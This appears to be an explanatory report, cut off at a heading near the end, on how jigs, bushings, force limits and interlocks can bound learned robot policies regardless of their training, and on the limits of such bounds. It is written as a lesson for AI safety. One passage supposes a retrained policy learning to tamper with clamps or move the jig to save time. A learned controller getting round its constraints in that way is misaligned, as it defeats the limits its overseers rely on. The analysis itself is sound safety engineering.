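# Physical jigs and fixtures as boundaries for learned robot controllers, and what AI safety can borrow from them

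## What jigs, fixtures and learned robot policies are

Jigs and fixtures are devices that hold a tool or a part in a set position while work goes on. Workshops used them long before the industrial age, and factories came to depend on them because they let people of very different skill make matching parts. A learned robot policy is a much newer kind of controller that gets its movements from training on data, whereas older robots follow a program that an engineer wrote. A factory can combine the two, with a learned policy moving the arm and a jig setting where the tool ends up. Whether the jig still works in that arrangement is a practical question for robotics, and it interests people who work on AI safety because they too want simple devices that limit complicated controllers.

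To drill holes in an aircraft wing, workers first fix a metal plate, called a drill jig, to the wing. In a typical jig, each hole has a hardened steel lining, called a bushing, and the drill passes through it into the wing. In manual drilling, the operator fits the end of a drilling unit into the jig, locks it there, drills, unlocks it and moves to the next hole, according to Engineering Update's *FANUC Partners with Electroimpact & Luebbering to Automate Airframe Drilling* (2024). The article also describes the ADUbot, from the robot maker FANUC and its two partners, in which a robot arm takes over these steps. A person still fixes the jig to the wing. The robot then scans targets on the jig to correct for its own position, uses force control to fit the drilling unit into the jig, and starts the drill. Engineers program this sequence beforehand.

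If a learned policy replaces the program, the arm approaches along a slightly different path each time, and sometimes it bumps the plate and has to try again. But any hole it does drill through a given bushing has the same position and angle as the last one, because the bushing determines both. FANUC uses a similar argument to sell the ADUbot. Oliver Selby, the company's head of sales in the UK, says customers save months because the robot uses tools that have already passed validation. On this view, the approval belongs to the tool and the process, so it survives a change in who or what moves the tool. That leaves open whether it also survives a change to a controller that nobody programmed, and whether it covers what the arm does before it reaches the bushing.

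### Jigs and fixtures

Carr Lane, a manufacturer of jigs and fixtures, notes in *Jig & Fixture Definitions* that people often use the two words interchangeably, and that both devices hold, support and locate the workpiece. In its definitions, a jig also guides the cutting tool, usually through drill bushings, while a fixture only provides a reference for positioning it. The machinist sets the cutter's position against a block on the fixture, with a thin gauge as a spacer, and the machine then has to keep the cutter on course. Under another convention, the device is a fixture if the tool moves to the part and a jig if the part moves to the tool.

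The simplest way to distinguish jigs from fixtures is by function. A jig guides a tool along a fixed path or to a fixed place, while a fixture locates and holds a part. A drill plate is therefore a jig, and a vise with a locating pin is a fixture. In a key-cutting machine, the original key is a jig because it guides the cutter along the blank. Many real devices do both jobs. Where the difference doesn't matter, this report uses "fixture" for both.

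The difference can matter a good deal for a robot because a jig constrains the tool during the cut. A fixture without a jig positions the part but leaves the tool free to go anywhere the arm can reach, so the hole's accuracy depends on the controller.

### Repeatability and accuracy

Repeatability is how closely repeated attempts agree with one another, and accuracy is how closely they agree with the intended result. Quality Magazine's *Helping Robots Stay on Target* explains that a robot may return to the same location with very little error even when that location is wrong. Robot makers advertise only repeatability in their brochures, with figures between 0.01 and 0.1 mm, according to Robohub's *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots* (2014). The international standard behind those figures defines repeatability through repeat visits to the *same* commanded position. A learned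 policy may command a slightly different position on each attempt, so a buyer can infer little from the arm's advertised repeatability about where the policy will put the tool.

A jig provides repeatability from outside the controller, but it also introduces its own errors. If a toolmaker sets a bushing half a millimetre too far to the left, every panel's hole will be off by the same amount, whoever drills it. Comparing the panels with one another won't reveal the error because they all have it, and averaging over more panels won't reduce it as it would a random error. Somebody has to measure a panel against the drawing. The accuracy of the finished part therefore depends on the people who made and mounted the jig, and a better controller cannot correct their mistakes.

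### Pye's two kinds of workmanship

In *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968), the furniture designer David Pye draws a distinction that applies here, between the workmanship of risk and the workmanship of certainty. In the workmanship of risk, such as writing with a pen, the quality of the result depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care right up to the end. In the workmanship of certainty, such as printing, the apparatus fixes the result before the first saleable object exists. Printing also took a great deal of judgement, but people exercised it earlier, on the type and the machinery, and after that every copy looks the same. Pye's test, quoted by the woodworking blog Black Dog's Woodshop, is "Is the result predetermined and unalterable once production begins?"

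Pye said that his distinction applies within both handwork and machine work, though readers have often taken it for a distinction between the two. In his example, a dentist holding a power drill works at high risk, while a workman turning a hand-cranked drill press runs perhaps a five per cent risk. The risk is to the object rather than the worker, as Klein points out in *The Risk is to the Object Itself*. Even the workmanship of certainty can involve jams. Most work lies between risk and certainty because makers keep finding ways to cut the risk. Someone who wants a straight line, for example, uses a ruler, which Pye calls a jig.

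Klein also mentions Pye's intermediate case, the typewriter. A typist can spoil the page in many ways, but an N will never look like a U. Similarly, a learned policy using a drill plate can skip a hole, use the wrong bushing or scratch the panel, but it cannot shift a hole by a millimetre.

Pye found certainty in its pure state in full automation, but learned policies don't fit his scheme. Nobody touches the work once it starts, yet the result of a freehand cut still depends on what the camera captures and what the policy computes from it at each moment. Judgement went into the training beforehand, just as the printer's judgement went into the type, but a piece of type prints one shape, whereas a trained policy produces different movements for different images. The result is therefore not predetermined when the work begins, as Pye's definition of certainty requires. A jig predetermines the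 position of the hole but leaves nearly everything else the arm does dependent on the policy.

### How a learned policy works

A robot policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into movements. A learned policy gets this rule from training. The kind that gets the most attention is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works on these and related models, starting just before RT-2, the 2023 Google model that introduced the term. Developers usually begin with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot data. Most of the recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the model's adjustable numbers.

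The policy is a conditional probability π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ holds the camera images at time t, the instruction, and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. The output Aₜ is an action chunk, a short sequence of H future movements. The controller can execute only the first few, then take new images and compute a new chunk, as *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes. Chunks help because small errors build up faster when a policy predicts one step at a time, and because large models are slow. NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to compute 16 movements, which the robot executes at 120 per second, so a chunk covers a little over a tenth of a second.

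The numbers come from training, which has two main forms. In the first, people demonstrate the task. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, sells a set-up for this. Its vice president Anders Billesø Beck explained in Tech Briefs in July 2026 that an operator guides a "leader" arm by hand while a "follower" arm mirrors it, and the system records motion, force and images. A training program then adjusts the parameters until the policy's predicted movements are close to the recorded ones. The amount of data varies widely. Kadam and Parsa list a method called ACT, which learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations, and π0, a widely used general model from the company Physical Intelligence, which trained on about 10,000 hours of data.

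The second way is reinforcement learning, in which the robot makes attempts and training favours the actions that earned more reward. One such method, RECAP, combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts. On its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Trial and error can damage equipment, though. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports training a soldering policy on demonstrations instead, after practice runs kept breaking the tips of the soldering iron and the cable.

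### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the code

A conventional robot program lists the positions the arm will move to, so an engineer can look up where it will go. The source code of a learned policy is a fairly general recipe for multiplying and adding numbers, and the same code with different parameters would fold shirts. The policy's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, none of which individually encodes a rule such as "stay above the table". Engineers can run the policy and watch what it does, but only on the images they try. Many policies are also partly random. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) contrasts policies that return one fixed action with generative ones, which represent a range of possible behaviours and pick from it, so two runs from an identical image can differ.

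Some recent systems, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from autumn 2026, instead control robot arms by writing and running control code. An engineer could in principle read that code before it runs, but the model that writes it is no easier to interpret than other learned controllers.

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) point out that a policy trained to copy demonstrations, even good ones, has no formal guarantee of safety, and that more data brings it closer to the demonstrator without ruling out a dangerous movement. In their experiments, they trained π0 further on 300 expert demonstrations of picking up objects and putting them in a box. The arm still frequently hit the table in the easiest task. In the two harder tasks, it often got the object into the box but knocked over obstacles on the way.

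Learned policies can also face distribution shift, a difference between the situations they were trained on and those they meet in use. Kadam and Parsa report that π0 and OpenVLA, an openly available model, both succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. When testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both fell to 0%. In a second group of tests, a new camera viewpoint or a new starting pose for the robot cut success from about 95% to under 30%. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) attributes the camera's effect to the models' reliance on flat images with no information about where the camera stands, which ties them to the viewpoints in their training data.

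Physical robots show the same weakness. *One View, One Action* (2026) reports average success rates on three tasks, including stacking blocks and cups, of 26.7% after a change of camera view and 30.0% after a change of starting pose. The paper's new method raised these rates to 60.0% and 56.7%, but the improved policy still failed about four times in ten. These figures are rough because each task was tried only five times in each setting.

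Apart from any effect it has on the tool, a fixture holds the part in the same place every time, which removes one of the changes that reduced those scores to zero. It cannot correct for a camera that someone has knocked out of position.

### The question

Beck's article in Tech Briefs presents learned control largely as a way to stop depending on fixtures, since a robot that adjusts to a crooked part does not need the part held straight. But Beck also says that factories still require predictable behaviour, and proposes enforcing limits on motion and force at the control level, outside the learned model. This is a vendor's description without test results, but Beck identifies the right problem, which is whether a part of the system that was not learned can limit what the learned part can do, and for which harms.

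"Limit" here means a boundary, a restriction that holds whatever the controller commands. This guarantee is only as reliable as the assumptions it lists, for example that the bushing has not worn and that the jig has not slipped on the wing.

A drill jig is very good at preventing holes in the wrong place relative to its plate. The steel plate may not prevent excessive force as the drill goes in, but a limit on the motors might. The arm can also drill through the correct bushing into the wrong panel, or make a correct movement while a colleague's hand is in the way, without violating any geometric limit. Nor can a jig make the arm do the job. If the policy never finds the bushing, the panel stays undrilled even though every limit holds.

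## How a physical fixture limits a tool's motion

A rigid object has six degrees of freedom, since it can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. *Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping* (Carpin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives three values for an object's position and three for its orientation. A fixture removes some of these freedoms. How well it does so depends on which motions its contacts block, how much play they leave and how hard something pushes on them.

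### Six contacts and a clamp

Machinists usually locate a part by the 3-2-1 rule. For a rectangular block, they put three supports underneath, two stops against a long side and one stop at the end. The supports keep the block from sinking or tilting, the side stops fix its sideways position and keep it from turning on the table, and the end stop fixes its position lengthwise. A block that touches all six contacts can sit in only one position, so IEEE describes the six points as removing all six degrees of freedom.

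That description assumes that the block stays in contact with the supports and stops. A steel stop can only push on a part, so it blocks motion in only one direction. Carr Lane's *Guide To Locating & Clamping Principles* therefore counts each direction separately, which gives twelve motions instead of six. The three supports prevent five of these, because they keep the block from moving down and from tilting either way about each horizontal axis. The side stops prevent three more and the end stop prevents one. Clamps have to prevent the remaining three, which are lifting off the supports, sliding away from the side stops and sliding away from the end stop.

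To hold an object completely, frictionless contacts must outnumber its degrees of freedom by at least one. A bead on a wire has one degree of freedom, so it needs two stops, one on each side. A flat shape in a plane needs at least four contacts and a solid object at least seven, a result that *Optimized Synthesis of Snapping Fixtures* (2019) traces to work begun in the 19th century. An object held this way is in form closure, meaning that it cannot move unless something bends or breaks. Six locators and one well-aimed clamp provide seven contacts, but they achieve form closure only if the object's shape suits them. Even in the plane, three locators and one clamp cannot hold some polygons this way, however they are arranged.

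Unlike a solid stop, a clamp holds only up to a certain force. Carr Lane advises designers to direct the main cutting forces into the locators and use the clamps to hold the part against them. In drilling, the thrust presses the part onto its supports for most of the cut, but the drill can lift the part as it breaks through the far side, and the clamps must resist that lift.

*Planning a Shared Modular Fixture Layout Across Robotic Disassembly Stages* (Pan, Kiyokawa and Harada, 2026) describes a fixture that holds an electric screwdriver or a shaver on three soft suction supports while a robot takes it apart. Each support has a maximum pull, from 7.5 newtons for the smallest model to 85 for the largest. A program chooses and places the supports to suit the loads predicted for each stage. In tests, the loads from the robot's work left average margins of 66.9% for the screwdriver and 81.6%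 for the shaver. Those margins would not cover a controller that pushed much harder than predicted.

Extra locators do not always help. A three-legged milking stool stands firmly on an uneven floor, whereas a four-legged one may rock. Slocum (2009), in *Kinematic Couplings*, uses the milking stool as an example of exact constraint, in which the contacts remove each degree of freedom once. Carr Lane similarly warns against using two locators to control the same movement, because parts vary in size and few parts will touch both.

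Locators also align a part more accurately when they are farther apart. If one of two side stops is 0.025 mm out of place, the part is tilted by 0.25 milliradians when the stops are 100 mm apart and by 2.5 milliradians when they are 10 mm apart. (A milliradian is about a seventeenth of a degree, or one millimetre sideways per metre of length.) The angle is the small error divided by the distance between the contacts, and the same calculation gives the tilt of a drill in a bushing.

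### How far a drill can lean in its bushing

A drill needs a little room to turn. *Bushings Get It Straight* (Taylor, 1995) recommends a clearance of 0.0001 to 0.0007 inches (about 0.0025 to 0.018 mm) between the tool and the bore of the bushing. The example here uses a slightly looser fit, with a bore 0.02 mm wider than a 6 mm drill. The bushing is 12 mm long, because Carr Lane's *Comprehensive Guide to Drill Bushing Installation* suggests a length of about twice the hole's diameter.

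The drill leans furthest when it touches one side of the bore at the top and the opposite side at the bottom. Its axis then shifts sideways by the whole clearance, c, over the length of the bushing, L. The greatest tilt is

θ = c / L = 0.02 / 12 ≈ 0.0017 radians,

or about 1.7 milliradians. Where the drill leaves the bushing, its axis is off centre by half the clearance, 0.01 mm, and the error grows from there. At a distance z beyond the exit it is at most

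e = c/2 + z × c/L.

The formula is the same whoever or whatever drives the drill. At 20 mm, it gives an error of 0.01 + 20 × 0.0017, or about 0.043 mm. Those 20 mm might be a 6 mm gap, which lets the chips escape, and a hole 14 mm deep. At the surface of the part, the error is only about 0.02 mm.

Doubling the length of a drill bushing halves the drill's greatest possible tilt, and mounting the bushing closer to the part leaves the error less distance to grow. But chips limit how close the bushing can be. Carr Lane recommends a gap of about half the drill's diameter for cast iron, which breaks into fine chips, and at least a full diameter for aluminium, which comes off in long strings.

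Dentists use the same device when they drill into the jaw through a metal sleeve in a plastic guide. In *CAD/CAM implant surgical guides*, Apostolakis and Kourakis (2018) calculated the errors that the sleeve allows for a range of dimensions. In the worst case, a sleeve 4 mm long with a clearance of 0.41 mm allowed a tilt of 5.9° and an error of 2.8 mm at the tip of the implant. The two formulas above give the same figures. But a review they cite found errors at the tip of up to 7.1 mm in real operations. Scanning the patient, making the guide and seating it in the mouth all add errors that the sleeve cannot correct.

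The clearance also changes with use. Taylor lists tool impact, poor alignment, hard materials and an oblique angle of entry among the causes of wear in bushings. A learned policy that keeps bumping the bushing on entry could therefore wear it out sooner than a well-programmed robot would, which would loosen the bound even though the formula has no term for the controller. If wear doubles the clearance to 0.04 mm, the bound at 20 mm also doubles, to 0.087 mm.

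### Why the bound needs a limit on force

The calculation so far treats the drill, the bushing and the plate as perfectly rigid, which real steel is not. Suppose that together they have a lateral stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre, meaning that a sideways force of a million newtons would in theory bend them by a metre. A side force of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg mass, then bends them by

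100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001 m = 0.1 mm.

This is more than twice the 0.043 mm that the clearance allowed. To keep the bending below 0.01 mm, the side force would have to stay under 10 newtons. The geometric bound therefore holds only if something other than the bushing limits the force.

A fairly small mistake by the controller can produce a force of this size. Suppose an arm has a tenth of the jig's stiffness, and its policy commands a position 1 mm to the side of the bushing after the drill has entered. The arm and the jig act like two springs pulling against each other. The arm deflects by about 0.91 mm and the jig by about 0.09 mm, with a force of roughly 91 newtons between them. The jig reduces the policy's error to about an eleventh of its size, but the hole is still off by the 0.09 mm that the jig deflects.

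A flexible arm is an advantage in this arrangement because it presses less hard on the jig for the same mistake, but without a jig, flexibility is a serious problem. Industrial robots can be up to 100 times less stiff than conventional computer-controlled machine tools, and their stiffness depends heavily on the arm's pose, according to *Flatness Based Control of an Industrial Robot Joint Using Secondary Encoders* (2021). *Cost-Efficient Drilling Using Industrial Robots with High-Bandwidth Force Feedback* (Olsson, Haage and colleagues, 2010) describes how a robot's drilling head "skates" across the surface as the arm presses it into place, and how the cutting forces then push the arm off course. Olsson, Haage and colleagues used fast force feedback to press the head firmly against the part before drilling. Hettasch's *A Generalisable Stiffness Metric for Joint Configuration Optimisation of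 Serial Manipulators* reports a correlation of 0.93 between a measure of the arm's stiffness in a given pose and its sideways error during drilling.

Bending may also explain a result in dentistry. *Accuracy of Metallic-Sleeved Versus Sleeve-Free Surgical Guides in Static Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery*, a review that pools earlier studies, cites one in which the angular error grew with the distance between the guide and the jaw. Clearance alone would tilt the drill by the same angle at any distance, but a longer unsupported stretch of drill bends more easily. The jawbone could also have deflected the drill.

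### What the bushing leaves free

Except for the play its clearance allows, a bushing blocks two sideways movements and two tilts, which are four of the drill's six degrees of freedom. The drill can still spin and slide along its own axis, so the bushing doesn't keep it from going too deep.

Apostolakis and Kourakis calculated that play in the sleeve could change a dental implant's depth by less than 0.1 mm, but two studies they cite measured average depth errors of about 0.9 mm, so a tight sleeve would not have prevented those errors. They suggest the seating of the guide and the roughness of the printed sleeve as possible causes.

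A stop collar, a ring on the drill that hits the top of the bushing at a set depth, would remove some of the remaining freedom. It only stops the drill from going deeper, so the drill can still come out at any time, including halfway through the hole. A lock between the drilling unit and the jig, like the one on the ADUbot, can prevent that by holding the tool in place until something releases it. The release is then one more action that a controller can get wrong.

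Even a full set of stops limits only where the drill can be. The controller still sets how fast the drill turns, how hard it pushes (the thrust), how long it keeps turning at the bottom of the hole (the dwell) and how quickly it withdraws. A drill that dwells too long can overheat the material even if the hole is in the right place. Designers can limit these quantities too, for instance with a single-speed gearbox, a pressure valve that caps the thrust or a timer that cuts the power. Each device leaves the controller less to set, but relies on a further assumption, such as that nobody has changed the valve's setting.

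Stops can also prevent some mistakes in loading the part. Carr Lane describes a block on the fixture that fits into a cavity in the workpiece, so the part will not go in upside down. A similar block could keep the wrong panel out of a drill jig if its shape differs from the right panel's somewhere the block can reach.

### Wedging and jamming

The discussion so far has assumed that the drill is already inside the bushing. Getting a tool or pin into a close-fitting hole is a separate problem, and engineers call its standard form peg-in-hole insertion. *Rigid Part Mating*, Whitney's (2004) lecture notes for an MIT course, divides insertion into phases. The peg approaches the hole, slides down the chamfer (the hole's bevelled edge), touches one wall, and then usually touches two opposite walls before it lines up.

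Both main failures happen while the peg touches two walls. A peg with tilt θ reaches this state at a depth of about l = (D − d)/θ, where D is the hole's diameter and d is the peg's. This is the bushing formula solved for length instead of tilt.

In wedging, the peg gets stuck because the walls squeeze it. Friction lets each wall push at an angle instead of straight out from its surface, up to a limit set by the coefficient of friction, μ. If the two points of contact are close enough together in depth, the forces from the two walls can point straight at each other. They then cancel out and hold the peg in compression, whatever force the robot applies to push it in. This can happen when l/D is less than μ. In terms of tilt, the condition is

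θ > c/μ,

where c now stands for the clearance as a fraction of the hole's diameter. For a 6 mm pin with 0.02 mm of clearance, c is about 0.0033. If μ is 0.2, the pin can wedge when it enters more than about one degree out of line, and it will do so within the first 1.2 mm. Lower friction helps, and so does a better angle at the start, because the pin then touches both walls deeper in the hole.

Jamming is easier to fix, because a push in a better direction frees the peg. It happens when too much of the robot's force presses the peg against the wall and too little drives it down the hole. With contact at a single point, the peg jams once the sideways force exceeds the downward force divided by the coefficient of friction, μ. If μ is 0.2, that limit is five times the downward force. A twisting force can also jam the peg. Whitney shows that the range of pushes that work widens as the peg goes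 deeper.

Neither failure puts a hole in the wrong place, but the controller's response can be dangerous. Pushing harder doesn't fix wedging and can exceed the force limit. In *Zero Wrench Control via Wrench Disturbance Observer for Learning-free Peg-in-hole Assembly* (2026), a gentle controller inserted the peg slightly and then got stuck, while two others built up so much contact force that the robot made an emergency stop. The paper's own controller, which continually releases any force the insertion doesn't need, succeeded from all 15 starting angles tested.

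### The remote centre compliance

Robots have difficulty sensing and correcting each small error. Whitney estimates that if an arm moving at 10 inches per second meets the chamfer with the peg 0.05 inches off, the arm must respond at around 50 cycles per second to correct the error. He concludes that no arm with a practical reach can do this. The torque needed to move a mass grows with the square of the arm's length and with the inverse square of the time allowed. A learned policy adds its own delay. GR00T N1, for example, can produce at most about 15 new plans a second.

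In the 1970s, Whitney and colleagues at the Draper Laboratory found a way to let a mechanism make the correction. Drake (1978) named the idea in the title of his thesis, *Using compliance in lieu of sensory feedback for automatic assembly*. Compliance is how readily a part gives way under force. The device, called a remote centre compliance, fits between the robot's wrist and its gripper. According to the laboratory's patent, *Remote center compliance system*, it requires "no energy sources, no people, and no sensors and servos".

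An ordinary gripper bends at a point well above the tip of the peg, so when the tip hits one side of the hole, the wall pushes it sideways and rotates the peg further out of line. This increases the force on the tip, which rotates the peg even more.

The Draper device has two flexible stages. One has three thin, parallel rods that let the gripper shift sideways without turning. The other has three rods that slant inwards towards a single point at or near the tip of the peg. This point is the remote centre, and the slanted rods let the peg rotate about it. A sideways push at the tip shifts the peg without tilting it, so the peg moves over the hole as it slides down the chamfer. Once the peg touches both walls of the hole, they twist it about its tip until it lines up. In Whitney's measurements with the centre at the tip, almost no insertion force remained after the peg had crossed the chamfer.

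The device works only if the peg lands on the chamfer and the remote centre matches the peg's length. The patent notes that the rods can collapse if a part jams and the mechanism takes the full force of the machine. To prevent this, it describes another arrangement that puts the slanted rods in tension.

Newer systems produce the same effect in other ways. *Towards Generalized Robot Assembly* (2023) uses a compliant robot to limit jamming and compares this directly to a remote centre compliance. In *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion* (2025), a soft wrist rotates the peg into line although the arm only moves sideways. *A Unified Control Architecture for Macro-Micro Manipulation* (2026) uses an active version, with motors and force control. Its system took an average of 6.56 seconds to put a 16 mm peg into a 16.8 mm hole, compared with 19.35 and 29.77 seconds for two other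 methods, over ten attempts each. An active system can adapt to new parts, but Whitney points out that force feedback can be slow or unstable, whereas the passive device is stable.

### Confining and funnelling

Once a drill is inside a bushing, the steel bore confines its motion by resisting any sideways movement, including movement the controller commands. A chamfer backed by a remote centre compliance instead funnels motion, guiding pegs that arrive in slightly different places into the same hole.

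Funnelling depends much more on the controller. The peg has to arrive within reach of the chamfer, and the robot has to keep pushing roughly downwards. If the policy pulls the peg out again or pushes it hard to one side, the chamfer does little to stop it. A funnel also needs the right shape and friction, and not all parts are "force-assemblable". Schimmels and Peshkin use this term in *Admittance Matrix Design for Force Guided Assembly* for parts where the contact force at every possible misalignment carries enough information to specify a motion that reduces the error.

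When parts suit it, funnelling can support a guarantee. In *A Sensorless Insertion Strategy for Rigid Planar Parts*, Balkcom, Trinkle and Gottlieb (2002) plan pushes that are certain to seat a flat part correctly in a fixture without sensing. They work out which forces could lead to an unwanted kind of contact and exclude them all. The guarantee holds for a robot that applies the planned forces, so it would not cover a learned policy that chooses its own.

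Most drill jigs both funnel and confine the drill, because the bushing has a rounded entrance above a straight bore. If the rounding reaches 1 mm beyond the bore, a policy whose aim varies by half a millimetre will normally get the drill into the bore, which then sets the position of the hole. If the policy is off by 3 mm, the drill lands on the flat face of the plate, where neither the rounding nor the bore has any effect. The policy then determines whether the robot retries, presses harder or starts drilling into the jig.

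## The argument that a fixture can bound any controller

A bushing resists a sideways push in the same way whether a person, a program or a learned policy is behind it. This suggests a general argument that a fixture can rule out certain harms even if nobody understands the controller. It has four premises:

1. Within stated force limits, the fixture keeps the tool in a permitted set for every possible command.
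2. The controller can affect the world only through that tool.
3. The harm in question lies outside the permitted set.
4. The fixture has the right shape, stays in place and does not wear beyond its tolerance.

If all four are true, no policy can cause that harm, however its developers trained or retrained it.

For the drill plate, the harm might be a hole that ends more than 0.1 mm off its intended line. In the earlier example, clearance adds at most 0.043 mm of error. If the force limit keeps bending below 0.02 mm, the worst possible hole is about 0.063 mm off, so the harm lies outside the permitted set. This conclusion doesn't cover other harms, such as the arm scratching the panel or hitting someone, and each of those needs its own argument with its own permitted set.

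### Forward invariance

Control theorists have a formal version of the first premise. Write x for the state of the tool, meaning its position and velocity, and u for the controller's command. The state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, u),

where f describes the mechanics of the arm, the tool and the fixture. Let U be the set of admissible commands, here all those that respect the force limits. A set of states S is forward invariant if

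x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0, for every u(·) with values in U.

In words, a tool that starts in the set stays there whatever the controller does. The state should include velocity because a sudden force can bend a springy part up to twice as far as the same force applied slowly. A force that alternates at the part's natural frequency can bend it even further. "Every u" includes commands that shake the tool, so an engineer who tests a jig only with slow, steady pushes may set the force limit too high.

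*Dynamical Systems* (2023), a mathematical text, calls a set viable if at least one path from each starting point stays inside it, and invariant if all paths do. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the landing at the top of a staircase is viable, because a good controller can keep the machine there. A sturdy gate across the stairs makes the landing invariant, so the controller no longer has to be good. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* adds that invariance, unlike viability, depends on what the system does outside the set, so the steel around the bushing's bore has to push back.

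A learned policy π computes its commands from observations, so u(t) = π(o(t)). The definition covers every sequence of commands in U, including any that π produces. The proof doesn't depend on π, so we can apply it without knowing what the policy's billions of parameters encode or how it will respond to an unfamiliar image. Retraining replaces π with another policy, π′, but its commands are also in U, so the proof still applies. The same is true if the commands come from a random number generator or a saboteur.

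But U has to contain everything the arm can physically do. If the side force stays below 20 newtons only because the policy learned to push gently, the proof depends on the policy again. The limit has to come from outside the policy, such as from a weak motor or a clutch that slips.

Tölle and colleagues tested the claim about retraining with a software boundary. They trained Octo, an openly available robot model, to play air hockey in simulation, and ran each of five saved versions for 500 episodes. Without the boundary, the policy kept breaking the limits on the arm's position as training went on, even though its training data contained only safe demonstrations. Every version stayed within the limits when the boundary was in place, and both set-ups got better at scoring. The simulator supplied the exact state of the arm and the engineers wrote down the limits beforehand, so the experiment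 is a good test of the logic but provides little evidence about whether the premises would hold in a workshop.

### Force, and the way out of the bushing

An experimenter can measure how much a permitted set grows with force. Alevizakos, Stryga and von See (2024), in *Enhancing Implant Position Accuracy in Guided Implantology*, drilled into artificial bone through 3D-printed dental guides while a weight on a fishing line pulled the block sideways. With a large metal sleeve, the average error at the drill tip was 0.49 and 0.70 mm in the two blocks with a 100-gram weight, and 1.00 and 1.93 mm in the two with 500 grams. Without a metal sleeve, the error reached 3.92 mm. The results are noisy. With a smaller metal sleeve, the error averaged only 0.17 mm in one of the 500-gram blocks, and the researchers suspect mistakes in the drilling.

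Weights of one and two kilograms damaged the guide, the sleeve and the handpiece. A kilogram pulls with about 10 newtons, which is very little for an industrial arm. A steel plate would tolerate far more than printed plastic, but every jig breaks under some force and then no longer limits anything. The force need not be sideways. Taylor warns that chips packing between the spindle and the bushing can push the bushing through the jig plate, unless the bushing has a head wider than its hole.

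A more basic problem is that "withdraw" is an admissible command and the bushing does not block it, so the set of aligned positions inside the bushing is not forward invariant.

An engineer can fix this by choosing a larger set, in which the drill is either inside the bushing or not turning. To keep the system in that set, something has to prevent the drill from starting outside the jig and hold it in the bushing until it stops turning. A hardware interlock can do both, but the guarantee then depends on a switch and a latch as well as the jig.

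### Acting around the tool

If the arm also has a gripper, it can put the drill down, open the clamps, shift the plate by a centimetre, pick the drill up again and make a perfectly guided hole in the wrong place. Some jigs make this kind of tampering easy because their makers designed them for quick changes. Machine Design's *Drill bushings make for better more accurate holes* describes a bushing that machinists swap between drilling a hole and finishing it. A clockwise turn locks the bushing, so the drill's rotation won't work it loose, but a gripper could release it by turning it counterclockwise.

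If the second premise is true only because the current policy has never touched a clamp, an update to the weights can make it false. The next version might touch one, especially if its training rewards speed and shifting the jig saves time. The clamps therefore have to be out of the arm's reach or too stiff for it to open. A robot that places its own fixture can't meet this condition while placing it.

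A robot arm may still be able to move when its tool is locked into a jig. Many arms have seven joints, one more than they need to put a tool in a given position and orientation. *Multi-layered Safety of Redundant Robot Manipulators via Task-oriented Planning and Control* (2024) explains that such an arm can hold the same tool pose with more than one arrangement of its joints. The elbow can therefore swing sideways into someone while the bushing holds the drill in place.

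People have died because they watched only the working end of a robot. In 1984 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) published an alert about a worker trapped between the back end of a robot and a steel pole. This happened outside the working zone of the robot's arm, in an area the worker apparently thought was safe. The pole was itself there for safety, according to OSHA's *Robotics*, a web page from the US workplace safety regulator, which describes it as a "steel safety pole".

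Computer security has a close counterpart to this premise in the reference monitor, a 1972 idea described in *Science of Security Historical Perspective*. A reference monitor gets control at every event relevant to a security rule and blocks any event that would break the rule, and attackers cannot tamper with it. A drill jig controls only what passes through its bushings. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, likewise separates the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A plain steel jig observes nothing, so only the stiffness of its clamps resists a hand or gripper on them.

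### Harm inside the permitted set

If someone's hand is under the drill plate, the jig guides the drill to exactly the right place and the drill goes through the hand. A tighter bushing wouldn't prevent the injury, because the hand is in the path that the jig permits.

Conventional robots already cause accidents like this. In a talk on its enforcement work, OSHA listed two citations from 2020 to 2022, both issued after deaths, that referred to the robotics industry's standards. In one case, a machine struck a worker who was in an automated travel path. In the other, a robot completed its automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. Preventing such deaths takes a different boundary that keeps people out of the path while the machine moves.

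Whether a contact is harmful can also depend on factors that the robot's own limits don't cover, such as the shape of the object it holds. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports impact thresholds at the shoulder muscle of about 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 newtons for a cylinder. An arm limited to 200 newtons would stay below the threshold when holding the cylinder but could exceed it when holding the wedge.

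Two arms can cause a harm that neither would cause alone. Suppose they face each other across a bench, and mechanical stops keep each one at least 50 mm from the centre line. The arms cannot collide, but the gap between them can shrink to 100 mm, which is less than the depth of an adult's chest. They can therefore crush a person leaning between them without either arm leaving its permitted set. If only one arm were there, the person could move back.

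In symbols, if the stops make S₁ and S₂ forward invariant for the two arms, the combined set S₁ × S₂ is forward invariant too. The harm, H, is a set of combinations, each consisting of a position for the first arm, a position for the second and a place where a person is standing. If P is the set of places where people can be, the third premise requires that

H ∩ (S₁ × S₂ × P) = ∅,

meaning that no permitted combination is harmful. An engineer who checks the arms one at a time cannot establish this. Moving the stops back until the gap is always wider than a person would make it true by shrinking S₁ and S₂, and a fence would make it true by shrinking P.

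Trapping hazards are common enough that OSHA warns specifically about body parts getting caught between a robot and other equipment, according to EHS Today. A robot hand poses the same hazard on a smaller scale, because two fingers can pinch a body part that neither could hurt alone. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* found no standard that addresses the pinching and crushing hazards specific to hands with several fingers.

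### Wear, misplacement and wrong drawings

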